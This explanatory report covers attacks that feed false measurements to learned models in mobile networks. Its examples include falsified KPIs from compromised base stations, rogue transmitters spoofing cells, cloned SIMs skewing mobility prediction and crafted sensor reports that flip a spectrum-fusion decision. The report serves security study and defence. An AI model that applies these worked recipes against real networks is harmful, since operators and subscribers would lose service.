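# Attacks on the inputs of AI models in telecommunications networks through compromised sensors, base stations and user devices

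## What does a network's learned model measure, and who supplies the numbers?

An attack on an AI model's inputs falsifies the data that reach the model without changing the model itself. In telecommunications, those data are mostly measurements, such as signal strength, how busy a radio site is, and whether anyone is using a frequency. Mobile operators increasingly let learned models act on these measurements, for instance to move phones between radio sites or to save energy. The measurements come from a very large number of machines, only some of which the operator owns. Someone who controls a few phones, a few sensors or a single radio site can therefore feed false values to a model without access to the computer it runs on.

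### The parts of a mobile network

A user device, or user equipment (UE) in the technical standards, is anything with a mobile connection, such as a phone, a modem or a connected meter. It communicates by radio with a base station, which serves one or more coverage areas known as cells. The base stations together form the radio access network (RAN). The RAN connects to the core network, which checks subscribers' identities, tracks open connections and carries traffic onwards.

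For a long time a base station was a sealed product from one vendor. Open RAN (O-RAN) splits it into a radio unit, a distributed unit and a central unit, which different vendors can supply because the interfaces between them follow published specifications. O-RAN also adds a RAN controller, a software platform that reads performance figures called key performance indicators (KPIs) from the base stations and sends instructions back.

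The controller comes in two versions that differ in speed. The near-real-time version runs applications called xApps, which react within 10 milliseconds to 1 second. The non-real-time version runs rApps, which handle tasks slower than a second, typically at intervals of minutes to hours, according to RCR Wireless News' *AT&T deploys third-party rApp on live network using Ericsson AI platform* (2025). The rApps set policies and the xApps act within them. *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (Mayhoub, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of O-RAN data, also describes dApps, a research proposal for programs that run on the base station and react in under 10 milliseconds.

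Learned models can run in any of these places. Those on the controller steer traffic, detect anomalies, limit interference and divide one physical network into virtual "slices" for different customers. Models near the core can inspect traffic for intrusions. Models in a base station can estimate how the radio channel distorts a signal, or choose which device transmits next. A radio receiver can use a model to recognise the modulation of an incoming signal (how it encodes bits). This last use was already an established target for attacks when Wang, Sun and colleagues reviewed the field in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Machine Learning-Powered Networks* (2023).

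### Where the numbers come from

Mayhoub and colleagues sort O-RAN data into eight classes. Grouping the data more coarsely, by the machine that first produced each value, is enough to identify who could falsify it.

| Origin | Typical values | Usual path to the model |
|---|---|---|
| User device | Received signal power, channel quality, amount of data waiting to be sent, position | By radio to the base station, then to the controller |
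| Base station | Share of radio resources in use, throughput, number of connected users | Directly to the controller |
| Separate radio sensor | Signal samples, energy readings, a verdict of "occupied" or "free" | By a data link to a fusion centre |

The user device measures how well it receives the network. Received signal power (RSRP in the standards) is the strength of a known reference signal at the device's antenna. The channel quality indicator (CQI) is a small whole number that expresses how fast a transmission the device could currently decode. A base station has no antenna where the phone is, so it depends on the phone's report for both. A device can also compute its position from satellite signals and report it, but the network can estimate position from the timing of radio signals, which relies less on the device. Location and velocity are the only kind of supplementary information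 that the O-RAN specifications explicitly define for the slow controller to pass to the fast one.

The base station records what share of its resource blocks (the small units of time and frequency it assigns to devices) is in use, how much data it delivers, how often it retransmits and how many devices are connected. It averages or sums these values over time windows and sends them to the near-real-time controller over the E2 interface. A second interface, O1, carries longer-term counters from the same equipment to the management system, where the rApps use them.

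A machine can send numbers that another machine produced. The cell-level KPIs that Mayhoub and colleagues list include summaries of channel quality, which a base station can compile only from its devices' reports. An uncompromised base station can therefore pass on a false value as its own. The survey also cites an analysis in which signal power, signal quality, the channel quality indicator and the transmission format formed one tightly coupled group. Monitoring a few representatives of such a group instead of all its members would reduce the load on the network, but it would also leave fewer values against which to compare a suspicious one.

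Separate radio sensors matter mainly for spectrum sharing, in which one user may transmit on a frequency only while its main user is silent. The most detailed data a sensor can produce are I/Q samples, pairs of numbers that record the amplitude and phase of the radio wave. These samples take up a lot of space and can reveal what people are sending, so some O-RAN applications instead send a spectrogram, a picture of signal energy by time and frequency. In many sensing schemes, each sensor reports only one energy reading or a yes-or-no answer. A fusion centre then combines the reports to decide whether the frequency is free.

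### One phone's journey through traffic steering

Traffic steering is the choice of which cell serves which device. The simplest rule picks the cell with the strongest signal. The O-RAN Software Community, which publishes open-source O-RAN software, offers a method that instead predicts how good the service would be in each neighbouring cell. *Rogue Cell* (Aizikovich, Mimran and colleagues, 2025) simulates a network built around this method and describes the method's four xApps in enough detail to follow a value from start to finish. The numbers below are invented.

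A phone is at the edge of cell A, within range of cells B and C. It measures and reports a weak signal from A. Cell A adds its own figures for its load (90%) and the phone's data rate (2 megabits per second). The controller has already subscribed to these KPIs, so the base station sends them at regular intervals or whenever an agreed condition occurs. The first xApp, the KPI monitor, writes them into the controller's database.

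A second xApp searches the stored device figures every 10 milliseconds for users with unusually poor service. It uses an isolation forest, a model that repeatedly splits the data at random thresholds and counts how many splits it takes to isolate each point. A phone with 2 megabits per second among neighbours with 20 is isolated after very few splits, which marks it as an anomaly. The xApp sends a list of such phones to the third xApp, which handles the steering.

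The steering xApp now needs to know how the phone would fare elsewhere, and calls the fourth xApp, the predictor. For each neighbouring cell the predictor fits a vector autoregression, a model that forecasts several quantities at once from their own recent past:

$$\mathbf{y}_{t} = \mathbf{c} + A_1\mathbf{y}_{t-1} + \dots + A_p\mathbf{y}_{t-p} + \mathbf{e}_t$$

Here $\mathbf{y}_t$ is the list of KPIs at time $t$, the vector $\mathbf{c}$ and the matrices $A_1$ to $A_p$ hold coefficients learned from past data, $p$ is the number of past time steps used, and $\mathbf{e}_t$ is the error. With one past step and two KPIs, the equation for throughput might be next throughput = 2 + 0.9 × present throughput − 0.05 × present load in per cent. If the same coefficients apply to cells B and C, and cell B offers 10 megabits per second at 40% load, its forecast is 2 + 9 − 2 = 9 megabits per second. If cell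 C offers 7 at 60% load, its forecast is 2 + 6.3 − 3 = 5.3.

A policy from the slow controller sets the minimum improvement that justifies a move. Suppose it requires at least 50% more than the phone has now, which is 3 megabits per second. Both neighbours meet this requirement and B is better, so the steering xApp sends a control request to the base station. The base station acknowledges it and hands the phone over to B. The next reports arrive through B, and the loop starts again.

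None of the four xApps has a radio receiver. After the first step, they all work on stored copies of what devices and cells reported. A cell that understates its load would therefore raise its own forecast, and a device that reports bad reception might put itself on the list. Other designs replace the forecast with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error which handovers work best, but the model still needs reported measurements.

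### The vocabulary of attacks

Evasion means changing the input of a trained model so that it gives a wrong output. The standard textbook recipe is the fast gradient sign method, which Wang and colleagues gave in 2023 as:

$$\mathbf{x}^{adv} = \mathbf{x} + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\mathbf{x}} L(\mathbf{x}, y))$$

The vector $\mathbf{x}$ holds the true input values, $y$ is the correct answer and $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets worse. The gradient $\nabla_{\mathbf{x}} L$ shows whether raising or lowering each input value increases the loss. The attacker shifts every value by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction. In an O-RAN experiment summarised by Aizikovich and colleagues, Sapavath and colleagues used this method and a related iterative one, projected gradient descent, to attack an xApp that classifies interference. Small changes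 to the input led to wrong classifications, and the network lost capacity. The formula applies only if the attacker can change every value, a strong assumption when many separate machines supply them.

Poisoning means putting false data into a model's training data. If a cell reports falsely good figures for some weeks and the operator then trains a predictor on that history, the predictor may keep overrating the cell after its reports become accurate again. Telecom papers use the term inconsistently, and some apply it to false KPIs that enter a running control loop. Training data and live input are hard to separate in the traffic-steering loop anyway, because the predictor fits its models to reported KPIs and then forecasts from them. One false series can therefore distort both steps.

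An attacker who cannot inspect a model can build an imitation of it, called a surrogate model. One way is to send the target many inputs, record its outputs and train on the pairs. In *Rogue Cell*, the hostile cell trains a surrogate of the service predictor, uses it to find false KPIs that have the desired effect, and then reports those KPIs to the real predictor.

Three further terms describe what the attacker can see of the target:

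- **White-box** access means knowing the model's structure, its learned parameters and its loss function. An employee of the operator who copies the files of an interference classifier has it.
- **Black-box** access means seeing no more than inputs and outputs. The owner of a phone who can watch when the network hands it over, and knows nothing else, is close to this position.
- **Grey-box** access covers the ground between. A company that runs one cell might know from the public O-RAN software that the predictor is a vector autoregression, yet have no idea of its coefficients.

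Aizikovich and colleagues report that, in earlier work on a reinforcement learning model for traffic steering, projected gradient descent cut coverage by as much as 50% and jamming cut it by up to 25%. Projected gradient descent requires gradients from the model or a surrogate, while jamming requires no knowledge of the model. But the two attacks also disturb the network in different ways, so the difference in lost coverage doesn't cleanly measure how much knowledge of the model helps an attacker.

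### How much of this runs in real networks

Commercial networks have begun to use learned control on the slow controller. AT&T put an rApp from an outside developer on its live network in July 2025. According to TelecomTV's *The week in AI-native telco (31 Oct-6 Nov 2026)* (2026), Verizon announced in November 2026 that it would roll out Ericsson's controller across the United States within the year, after demonstrating AI-based traffic steering in a live environment. In their press release, Verizon and Ericsson describe rApps that adjust antennas around the clock in a fully automatic loop, and the companies report gains of up to 8.9% in downlink throughput. Humans keep more control at Rakuten Mobile and T-Mobile, where they set the limits within which closed loops work, according to Blackman's *AI-RAN cases start to stack (Telco Diary)* (2026).

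There is much less evidence of learned xApps in commercial service. As late as July 2026, Obiuwevwi, Rechowicz and colleagues, in *Enabling Real-Time AI in O-RAN*, treated running an AI model inside an xApp as something to build and measure for a research paper. Omdia's undated analysis *Unleash the 5G power* attributes the slower uptake of fast controllers to immature specifications and products, and to vendors who prefer to keep quick decisions inside their own base stations. The loop in *Rogue Cell* belongs to the fast controller, and its results come from a simulator, so they do not carry over directly to the rApps that Verizon is installing, although those rApps also depend on measurements from the radio network.

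AI within radio processing, marketed as AI-RAN, is mostly in trials. In March 2026 no operator had announced a commercial deployment, according to IEEE ComSoc's *AI-RAN Reality Check* (2026). Nokia (2026) reported that by October Elisa had run voice, data and video analytics together on such a platform in its Helsinki network and expected to evaluate commercial services in 2027. BT was preparing a live trial for 2027, and Deutsche Telekom had laboratory measurements.

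Open RAN has spread more slowly than its supporters hoped. Attwood, Yigit and Gabriel (2026), in *Open Network Index*, surveyed 50 large operators between March and May 2026 and found that 34% had deployed it in some form, but only 8% with equipment from several vendors. Even so, an operator may not control every base station its customers use. Aizikovich and colleagues cite Germany, where Deutsche Telekom and Telefónica Deutschland give each other access to thousands of sites, and Spain, where Vodafone and Orange share networks in rural and suburban areas. Sharing a site does not by itself put both companies' KPIs into one model, but an operator may then depend on equipment that somebody else runs.

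## How can control of a few reporting points change the model's input?

Misleading numbers can reach a network's model in three ways. A user device can behave unusually, so that the network accurately measures misleading behavior. A device can also report a value that differs from what it measured. Finally, an attacker can take over a base station, or the link that carries its reports, and change the figures. All three leave most of the network's measurements unchanged, but they can still alter the model's input in many places, because software usually combines measurements from several devices, cells and times before the model receives them.

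### Three routes to the input

*Wild Networks* (Apruzzese, Vladimirov and colleagues, 2022) describes an attacker who is an ordinary subscriber, with full control of her own phone but no access to the network's equipment. She can change the model's input by sending extra packets or padding them with junk data, and the network accurately records what her device did. The network's own software turns this traffic into features, so she can't simply add 5 to one feature and leave the others alone, as someone editing the features directly could.

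False reporting requires a device with altered software or hardware. *Mechanism Design for Base Station Association and Resource Allocation* (2012) gives a small example in which a base station divides three channels between two users. User 1's true channel gains are 2, 2 and 1, and user 2's are 0.5, 0.5 and 2. With truthful reports, user 1 gets the first two channels and user 2 gets the third. If user 2 instead claims gains of 3, 3 and 2, the base station gives it all three channels.

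User 2's data rate still depends on its true channels, but it rises because the two extra channels carry some data even though they are poor. User 1 gets nothing, and the total rate falls. If the base station puts one unit of power on each channel and the noise is also one unit, a channel with gain $g$ carries $\log_2(1+g)$ bits per second per hertz. User 2's rate then rises by more than 70%, from 1.58 to 2.75, while the total for both users drops from 4.75 to 2.75.

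Whether a device gains from a false channel report depends on how the network uses the report. A round-robin scheduler gives each device a turn regardless of its channel, so a false report brings no extra turns, according to *Impact of Channel State Misreporting on Multi-user Massive MIMO Scheduling Performance* (2018). A device can gain turns by exaggerating its channel quality if the scheduler favours devices with relatively good channels. It still can't receive data faster than its true channel allows, so *False-CSI Attacks in Power-Domain NOMA for 6G* (2026) treats exaggeration mainly as a way to manipulate rankings, such as who gets served next. These schedulers don't necessarily contain a learned model, but a learned scheduler that relies on the same reports is vulnerable in the same way.

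A compromised base station gives the attacker many measurement channels at once. *xDevSM* (2026), a paper on a framework for building xApps, explains that an xApp can subscribe to measurements for a whole base-station component, for one device or for several. A compromised component could therefore falsify both a cell's load and the individual records of the devices that cell serves.

In *KPI Poisoning*, Alimohammadi, Chatzimiltis and colleagues (2025) studied false reports from such a component and from an attacker on the E2 link to the controller. They emulated three base stations and 50 devices for three hours, and replaced some devices' KPIs with random values from an inflated distribution. A neural network trained to spot the replacements detected between 62% and 99% of them. It did better when the inflation was larger and when it had a longer series of reports, so an attacker who makes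 small changes is harder to detect. The experiment did not measure damage to the network. The team reasoned from how each application uses KPIs that traffic steering and energy saving face the most severe consequences.

### Why a secure report can still be false

When a phone joins a 5G network, the phone and the network prove to each other that they hold the same secret key. They then derive further keys from it to encrypt their messages and detect any alteration on the way. This confirms who sent a report and that it arrived unchanged.

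Suppose a phone receives a neighbouring cell at −110 dBm (a unit of signal power), but its altered software writes −80 dBm into the report. The phone encrypts the false number and adds a valid integrity code. The base station then decrypts the report and checks the code. Both steps succeed because neither compares the number with the signal the phone received.

The same gap exists between the base station and the controller. O-RAN uses certificates to authenticate the connection, but an attacker who controls a base station can use its valid certificate. Alimohammadi, Mayhoub and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework for Securing Near-Real-Time Operations in Open RAN* that neither certificates nor checks on newly installed xApps deal with false KPIs that arrive during operation. Checking message formats isn't enough either, because a false number can arrive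 in a well-formed message.

An outsider on the link who lacks the right keys can't alter a properly protected report unnoticed, so the attack works only if the cryptographic protection is missing, badly configured or broken.

### Honest phones and rogue transmitters

A phone can also pass on false information even when nobody has tampered with it. Every cell broadcasts synchronisation signals, which phones use to identify the cell and measure its strength. These signals are unencrypted and follow a pattern fixed by the cell's identity number, so a rogue transmitter can imitate them. A nearby phone then measures the rogue signal accurately but attributes it to the cell being imitated.

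Shaik and Borgaonkar (2018), in *LTE Network Automation under Threat*, used this weakness against self-organising 4G networks, in which base stations discover their neighbours and adjust their own settings. Their equipment cost about 300 dollars. In one attack, phones reported nonexistent cells, and legitimate base stations generated heavy signalling traffic trying to connect to those cells. In another, the rogue transmitter copied a base station's identity number. The apparent conflict made the base station restart, which took seven to eight minutes.

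Their third attack corrupted the network's performance statistics. A rogue transmitter copied the identity of a real neighbouring cell. When a phone reported the transmitter's strong signal, the network directed the phone to switch to it. The handover failed because the transmitter lacked the necessary keys, and the phone reported the failure against the real cell. After enough of these reports, the network could classify the healthy cell as faulty and sometimes disconnect it. The damage could continue after the transmitter was off, because the network adjusts its settings from statistics gathered over time.

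Shaik and Borgaonkar ran the active attacks on their own test devices in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves, so their claim that an attacker could interrupt service across two square kilometres goes beyond what they tested. But experts at two large European operators confirmed the underlying problems. The attacks exploited automation procedures and did not specifically target a learned model, but models have the same problem if they use phones' reports, which Shaik and Borgaonkar's slides label "Trusted and Unverified".

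Later work found the same weakness in 5G. *You have been warned* (2022) confirmed that 5G phones collect measurements from a malicious base station without verification, and that the network accepts them. Lutz and Valenti (2025), in *Bridging the Security Gap*, also describe how the base station handling a handover treats the false measurement as valid because it arrived over a secure link. 3GPP, the body that writes the mobile standards, uses the term "SON poisoning" for attacks on self-organising networks through falsified measurement reports. A 2019 3GPP draft called for protection against the configuration changes that such reports could cause, and *TR 33.809* (2023), also from 3GPP, still listed the problem as a key issue.

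Comparing reports from different phones only partly solves this. 3GPP's *E.2 Examples of using measurement reports* suggests using reports from several devices to filter out those of a rogue device. But many uncompromised phones near a rogue transmitter may report the same false cell, so their reports would agree. These reports can still expose the transmitter if its identity or frequency doesn't match the operator's records.

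### Splitting the input into two parts

A simple notation describes what these attackers can and cannot change. Let $\mathbf{x}$ be the list of all raw measurements at one moment, and divide it into two parts:

$$\mathbf{x} = (\mathbf{x}_A, \mathbf{x}_H)$$

The part $\mathbf{x}_A$ contains the measurements that the attacker can influence, and $\mathbf{x}_H$ contains the rest. The attacker adds a change, or perturbation, $\boldsymbol{\delta}$:

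$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \boldsymbol{\delta}, \qquad \boldsymbol{\delta} = (\boldsymbol{\delta}_A, \mathbf{0})$$

The zero means that the attack leaves every measurement in $\mathbf{x}_H$ unchanged. The fast gradient sign method, by contrast, normally changes every input value. $\mathbf{x}_A$ contains every measurement the attacker can influence, whoever owns the device, so it includes reports from honest phones near a rogue transmitter. If the attacker controls a base station, $\mathbf{x}_A$ also includes all the values the station can rewrite on their way to the controller.

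Reporting formats also limit the size of the change. In the simulation in *PRB Starvation at Slot Time via Rank Indicator Inflation* (2026), one of four phones misreports its rank, the number of parallel data streams it can receive. Its true rank is 2 and the largest rank it may report is 4, so it can inflate the report by at most 2. It cannot change or observe the other three phones' reports.

A malicious application inside the controller faces far fewer restrictions. With write access to the stored data, it can change measurements from honest devices after they have arrived safely, so $\mathbf{x}_H$ may be empty. O-RAN requires applications to authenticate themselves and limits which data each may use. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) explains how an attacker could get past these controls. An application could pass the initial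 checks while its malicious code is dormant, or an operator could mistakenly give it write permission when it only needs to read.

In *Robust Anomaly Detection in O-RAN*, Dayaratne, Pham and colleagues (2025) tested one consequence of such access by replacing letters in stored signalling messages with almost identical-looking characters from other alphabets. All ten versions of a conventional anomaly detector crashed at the first altered message. A detector based on a language model kept running but performed poorly, with F1 scores between about 0.09 and 0.32 (F1 combines missed attacks and false alarms into one measure, where 1 is perfect).

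How far such results apply to other attacks depends on the attacker's position in the network. According to Alimohammadi and colleagues, the interference-classification attack by Sapavath and colleagues also assumed a malicious xApp that altered the controller's database. The capacity lost in that experiment is therefore weak evidence of what an attacker could achieve by controlling only three phones or one cell.

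### How a local change spreads

Models rarely receive the raw $\mathbf{x}$. Software first computes features $\mathbf{z} = g(\mathbf{x})$ from it. A feature can depend on both parts of the input, so it can change even when $\mathbf{x}_H$ does not.

Suppose 50 devices each report a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB, and an attacker makes three of them report 30 dB instead. The model receives summaries of the 50 reports:

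| Feature | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 dB | 11.2 dB |
| Median | 10 dB | 10 dB |
| Standard deviation | 0 dB | about 4.7 dB |
| Maximum | 10 dB | 30 dB |
| Share of devices above 20 dB | 0% | 6% |

The new mean is $(47 \times 10 + 3 \times 30)/50 = 11.2$. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the values spread, is $20\sqrt{0.06 \times 0.94} \approx 4.7$. The median, or middle value, stays at 10 because 47 of the 50 devices still report 10. Robust averages used as a defence rely on this property. This one local change moved four of the five features. It also linked them, because with these honest reports the attacker can't raise the mean without raising the standard deviation.

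Real devices would not all report the same value. If the honest reports had a standard deviation of 5 dB, and the attacker added 20 dB to the reports of three typical devices, the standard deviation would rise only to about 6.9 dB. The mean would still rise by 1.2 dB, but the attack would be harder to notice.

The same three reports move the average further if the software converts decibels to ordinary ratios before averaging. Decibels are logarithmic, so 10 dB is a ratio of 10 and 30 dB is a ratio of 1,000. The mean ratio is then 69.4, or about 18.4 dB, so the average rises by 8.4 dB instead of 1.2 dB.

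A change in behaviour can similarly affect several of a model's inputs. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a model that uses summaries of network connections to distinguish active use, such as web browsing, from background traffic. Their attacker can increase the number of packets and bytes by sending more data. This also affects the recorded duration and the byte counts for each direction, and the contacted server may respond slightly differently. The attacker can't control these side effects precisely.

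When a model's input for each cell includes data from neighbouring cells, a false report from one cell also changes the inputs for its neighbours. Suppose each cell's input includes its own load and the average load of its six neighbours. If one cell understates its load by 30 percentage points, that average falls by 5 points for each of the six cells around it, so the inputs for seven cells change.

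A false report has a longer effect when the model's input includes past data. In a moving average of ten reports, one value that is 20 dB too high adds 2 dB to ten successive results. The service predictor described earlier uses $p$ past time steps, so one false KPI can enter $p$ successive forecasts. The scheduler in *PRB Starvation at Slot Time via Rank Indicator Inflation* keeps a memory of the data it has delivered to each device. A false report that gets a device scheduled once changes that memory, which then influences later scheduling decisions.

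The attack also leaves the honest measurements $\mathbf{x}_H$ unchanged only until the network acts. If a false forecast causes the controller to move 20 phones into cell B, cell B will truthfully report a higher load at the next step. The attack has then indirectly changed an honest measurement, and checking that measurement for accuracy would not reveal the attack.

### Cloned phones and mobility prediction

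*Attacks Against Mobility Prediction in 5G Networks* (Al Atiiq, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) studies an attack based mainly on unusual behaviour. The attack targets a model of the kind that could run in the Network Data Analytics Function, a part of the 5G core network that supplies forecasts to other parts. Such a model predicts where a phone will go next and how long it will stay, which allows the network to prepare capacity there in advance.

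Privacy rules make real movement data hard to obtain, so the study used a simulator from Ericsson with the locations of Airtel's base stations in India. It simulated 10,000 devices for each of three kinds of subscriber: office workers who commute, taxi drivers who travel to random destinations, and street vendors who wander within a limited area. The models were trained on four days of movement and tested on the fifth.

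For each connection to a base station, the model's input included the previous four base stations and connection times, the signal strength, nearby base stations, and the base station where the subscriber spent the most time. A prediction counted as correct only if both the next base station and the approximate length of stay were right. Without an attack, accuracy was 75.2% for office workers, 44.8% for taxi drivers and 37.6% for street vendors.

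The most effective attack used pairs of cloned devices with the same subscriber identity. The attacker leaves the two devices near different base stations and connects them alternately, so the network's records show one subscriber jumping back and forth, sometimes faster than anyone could travel. An attacker can clone a device by obtaining the secret key from its SIM card. Earlier researchers had extracted such keys from 3G and 4G cards. An attacker can also make a temporary clone without the key by using a false base station to steal the authentication data that the network generates for a subscriber.

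When a device is cloned, the network correctly records which base station each of the two devices uses, but wrongly treats them as one device. In a simpler version of the attack, the attacker carries a collection of phones along a chosen path, without using a false identity. This version is based on a 2020 demonstration that used a basket of phones to create a fake traffic jam in Google Maps.

With 100 cloned devices, the measured accuracy for office workers fell from 75% to 40%. Groups of five or ten clones did less damage than pairs because more devices were idle at any moment. By the team's count, ten devices produce 50 records when arranged in pairs, 20 in two groups of five, and 10 in one group of ten over the same period. Carrying phones around had little effect and slightly raised the measured accuracy for taxi drivers, because the carried phones were easier to predict than the taxis.

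Overall accuracy fell from 75% to 40% because the test now included many records that the model predicted badly. Al Atiiq and colleagues found no noticeable change in accuracy when they counted only the legitimate devices. Their software computed each subscriber's history separately, so the clones' movements did not enter anyone else's features.

A few devices could shift the average this far because they generated so many records. In the team's data, 200 devices in cloned pairs produced 142,560 records, more than the 110,811 from all 10,000 office workers. If the model got every hostile record wrong, about 88 hostile records for every 100 honest ones would reduce average accuracy from 75.2% to 40%.

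The clones could do real harm if the operator mistook the lower average for a change in people's habits and retrained the model on the new data. The clones' data would then affect predictions for honest subscribers. Al Atiiq and colleagues expected this to reduce accuracy but left testing it for future work, so their experiment shows only that clones can make the performance figure misleading.

The team also reported that k-means, a method that sorts data into groups of similar points, separated the clones' records from legitimate ones. In its example of one device of each kind, the legitimate device stayed connected for varying lengths of time, while the clone switched at constant intervals. An attacker could randomise the intervals, but longer stays would produce fewer records and weaken the attack. The team did not test k-means against randomised intervals.

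## How much must the attacker know?

An attacker who controls a few phones or sensors can change part of a model's input, but she also has to work out which change would do damage. Four kinds of knowledge help with that: which features the model uses, the current values of the other measurement channels, how the model turns its input into a decision, and what it has decided.

The company in the earlier grey-box example runs one cell and knows the service predictor's type but not its coefficients. It may also not know how busy the neighbouring cells currently are, or what the predictor has forecast for a particular phone. If the phone moves to another cell, the company learns something about the forecast but still doesn't know the neighbours' loads.

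General work on attacks against machine learning often doesn't consider whether the attacker knows the current values of the model's input. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of the field's first ten years, describes a perfectly informed attacker as one who knows the training data, the feature set, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. The list omits the input values because someone who alters a photograph normally has the whole photograph. In a mobile network, many machines supply the input, so an attacker can have an exact copy of the model and still be unable to calculate its decision because she can't see all the input values.

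### Control and knowledge are separate

An eavesdropper can know a value without being able to change it. *FGGM* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier attacks on base-station schedulers in which the attackers read other phones' channel reports, which were sent unencrypted, and falsified only their own. If the phones encrypted these reports, the attackers could no longer read the other phones' reports but could still falsify their own.

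In some systems, attackers can't learn the model's input by eavesdropping, even when the signal is unencrypted. The phone sends a known reference signal, and the base station estimates the channel from what it receives and uses that estimate as the input. An eavesdropper in a different place receives the signal over a different path, so her measurement doesn't match the base station's.

*Blind Adversarial Network Perturbations* (2020) studies an attacker who wants to mislead a model that analyses network traffic but must choose her change before she sees the traffic. In the basic version, she knows the model's structure and has samples that resemble its training data. She looks for one change that will mislead the model on any connection she adds it to.

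An attacker who knows the model can succeed even when they control few of its inputs. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020) tested an attack that uses the model's derivatives to decide which features to change. The success rate began to fall when the attacker controlled fewer than about 12 features, but with only five randomly chosen features, about 10% of the total, the attack still succeeded in slightly under half of the cases. These figures depend on the data and the model, so an operator can't use them to predict what someone who controls 10% of a network's sensors could do.

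### The myopic attacker

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that the usual attacker models assume more access to a 5G network than is realistic. An outsider would normally have to break into well-protected equipment to copy an AI model or watch its output. They therefore define a "myopic" attacker, who can observe only her own phones.

The attacker wants to harm the companies that run the network, for instance by causing poor service that triggers penalties in their contracts. She knows some of the features the model uses, but has no access to the model, its training data or its predictions. She controls only her own devices. She guesses a change in behaviour that might affect the features she knows about.

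Four sets of features describe the attacker's position. The first column below names them in plain words instead of the paper's symbols, and the second applies them to the model that separates active use from background traffic.

| Set | In the traffic example |
|---|---|
| All features the model uses | The complete list of connection statistics |
| Features the attacker knows about | Addresses, duration, ports, number of packets, number of bytes |
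| Features she deliberately influences | Number of packets, number of bytes |
| Features that change in fact | The above, plus duration and separate byte counts for each direction |

The attacker knows that the model uses duration but can't control the duration, and she doesn't know that the model counts sent and received bytes separately. Her extra traffic still changes all three features. She can deliberately change only the features she knows about, but her traffic can also change others.

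As before, $g$ turns raw measurements into features. An attacker who edits the features directly produces $g(\mathbf{x}) + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}$, while one who owns a phone changes the raw measurements and produces $g(\mathbf{x} + \boldsymbol{\delta})$. The phone's owner can't predict the resulting features exactly unless she knows $g$ and the other measurements that enter it.

The attacker also learns little from the network's response. The model's prediction goes to a network function, which may combine it with the state of the network and the actions of other devices. The network then responds to all users at once. If her connection slows down, she can't easily tell whether her change to the input caused it.

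Apruzzese and colleagues compare her with four more familiar attackers:

| Attacker | Knows | Sees the model's predictions | Can optimise the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | The model and all its features | Yes | Yes |
| Grey-box | Some of the features | Yes | Yes |
| Black-box | Nothing about the inside | Yes | Yes |
| No-box | All features and the training data | No | Yes |
| Myopic | Some of the features | No | No |

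A no-box attacker never interacts with the target model but can train a similar one and test changes to the inputs on it. A black-box attacker sends inputs to the target and uses its outputs to improve those inputs. A myopic attacker can neither test changes on a similar model nor use the target's outputs to improve them.

The entry for black-box attackers is a simplification. *Wild Patterns* points out that even they need a rough idea of what kind of features the system uses, because otherwise they wouldn't know which changes could affect its output.

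The myopic model may also underestimate what an attacker can observe. The phone owner in the earlier black-box example can watch handovers and get some usable feedback about a steering model. In shared spectrum, the fusion centre has to tell its users whether they may transmit, so an attacker among them learns its decision. The assumption of limited observation fits models whose results feed into a longer chain of decisions and are hard to see from outside, such as the division of resources between slices.

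Guessing may still be good enough. An attacker who wants to cause trouble doesn't need to find the smallest possible change or succeed every time, and can add more phones cheaply. Apruzzese and colleagues tried guessed changes against several kinds of network model and found them less effective than informed attacks but much easier to carry out.

### Three ways to choose a false report

An attacker who can calculate can define her problem more precisely. Let $\mathbf{x}'_A$ be the false reports she sends, $\mathbf{x}_H$ the honest measurements, and $S$ the set of reports that the format and any plausibility checks allow. The function $J$ measures the damage. For a yes-or-no decision, $J$ is 1 if the attack flips the decision and 0 otherwise.

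With full knowledge of the model and the honest values, she solves

$$\max_{\mathbf{x}'_A \in S} \; J(\mathbf{x}'_A, \mathbf{x}_H)$$

If she knows only how likely the different honest values are, described by a probability distribution $P$, she maximises the average damage:

$$\max_{\mathbf{x}'_A \in S} \; \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}_H \sim P}\big[J(\mathbf{x}'_A, \mathbf{x}_H)\big]$$

For a yes-or-no decision, this average is the probability that the attack works. She may not even know the distribution, only that the honest values lie within some range $B$. She can then look for the report whose worst result is as good for her as possible:

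$$\max_{\mathbf{x}'_A \in S} \; \min_{\mathbf{x}_H \in B} \; J(\mathbf{x}'_A, \mathbf{x}_H)$$

More knowledge of the honest values never reduces the average damage an attacker can do, because she can always ignore it and send what she would have sent anyway. The worst-case choice has the lowest guaranteed damage, but the guarantee holds for every combination of honest values in the range. All three formulas assume that she knows the model well enough to calculate $J$. If she doesn't, she has to estimate $J$ from a surrogate model.

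### Five sensors and two false reports

Suppose five sensors each report an energy level to a fusion centre, which treats the channel as busy if the mean is at least 10, meaning the reports total at least 50. The channel is busy, and three uncompromised sensors report 12 each, for a total of 36. An attacker who controls the other two sensors and wants the fusion centre to declare the channel free must make those two reports total less than 14.

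With full knowledge she can send 6.9 twice. The total is then 49.8 and the mean 9.96, just below the threshold.

If she knows only that each honest report lies between 11 and 14, their sum could be anything from 33 to 42. To be certain of success, she must allow for 42, so her two reports must add up to less than 8. At least one must then be below 4, much further from a normal reading than 6.9.

The fusion centre can limit the attack by rejecting every report below 6. The lowest two reports the attacker can then send are 6 and 6, which add up to 12. Her attack works only if the honest reports add up to less than 38. They actually add up to 36, so it would work, but she can't check that before she sends her reports.

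If the attacker also knows that the honest reports vary independently and are equally likely to fall anywhere between 11 and 14, she can calculate her chances. The honest sum has about a 62% probability of being below 38. If all three sensors instead always match one another, and their shared value is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, the probability is about 56%.

| What she knows about each honest report | Her reports must add up to | With reports below 6 rejected |
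|---|---|---|
| It is exactly 12 | Less than 14 | Certain to work |
| It is between 11 and 14 | Less than 8, to be certain | No certain attack exists |
| It is between 11 and 14, evenly spread and independent of the others | As little as possible | Works about 62% of the time |

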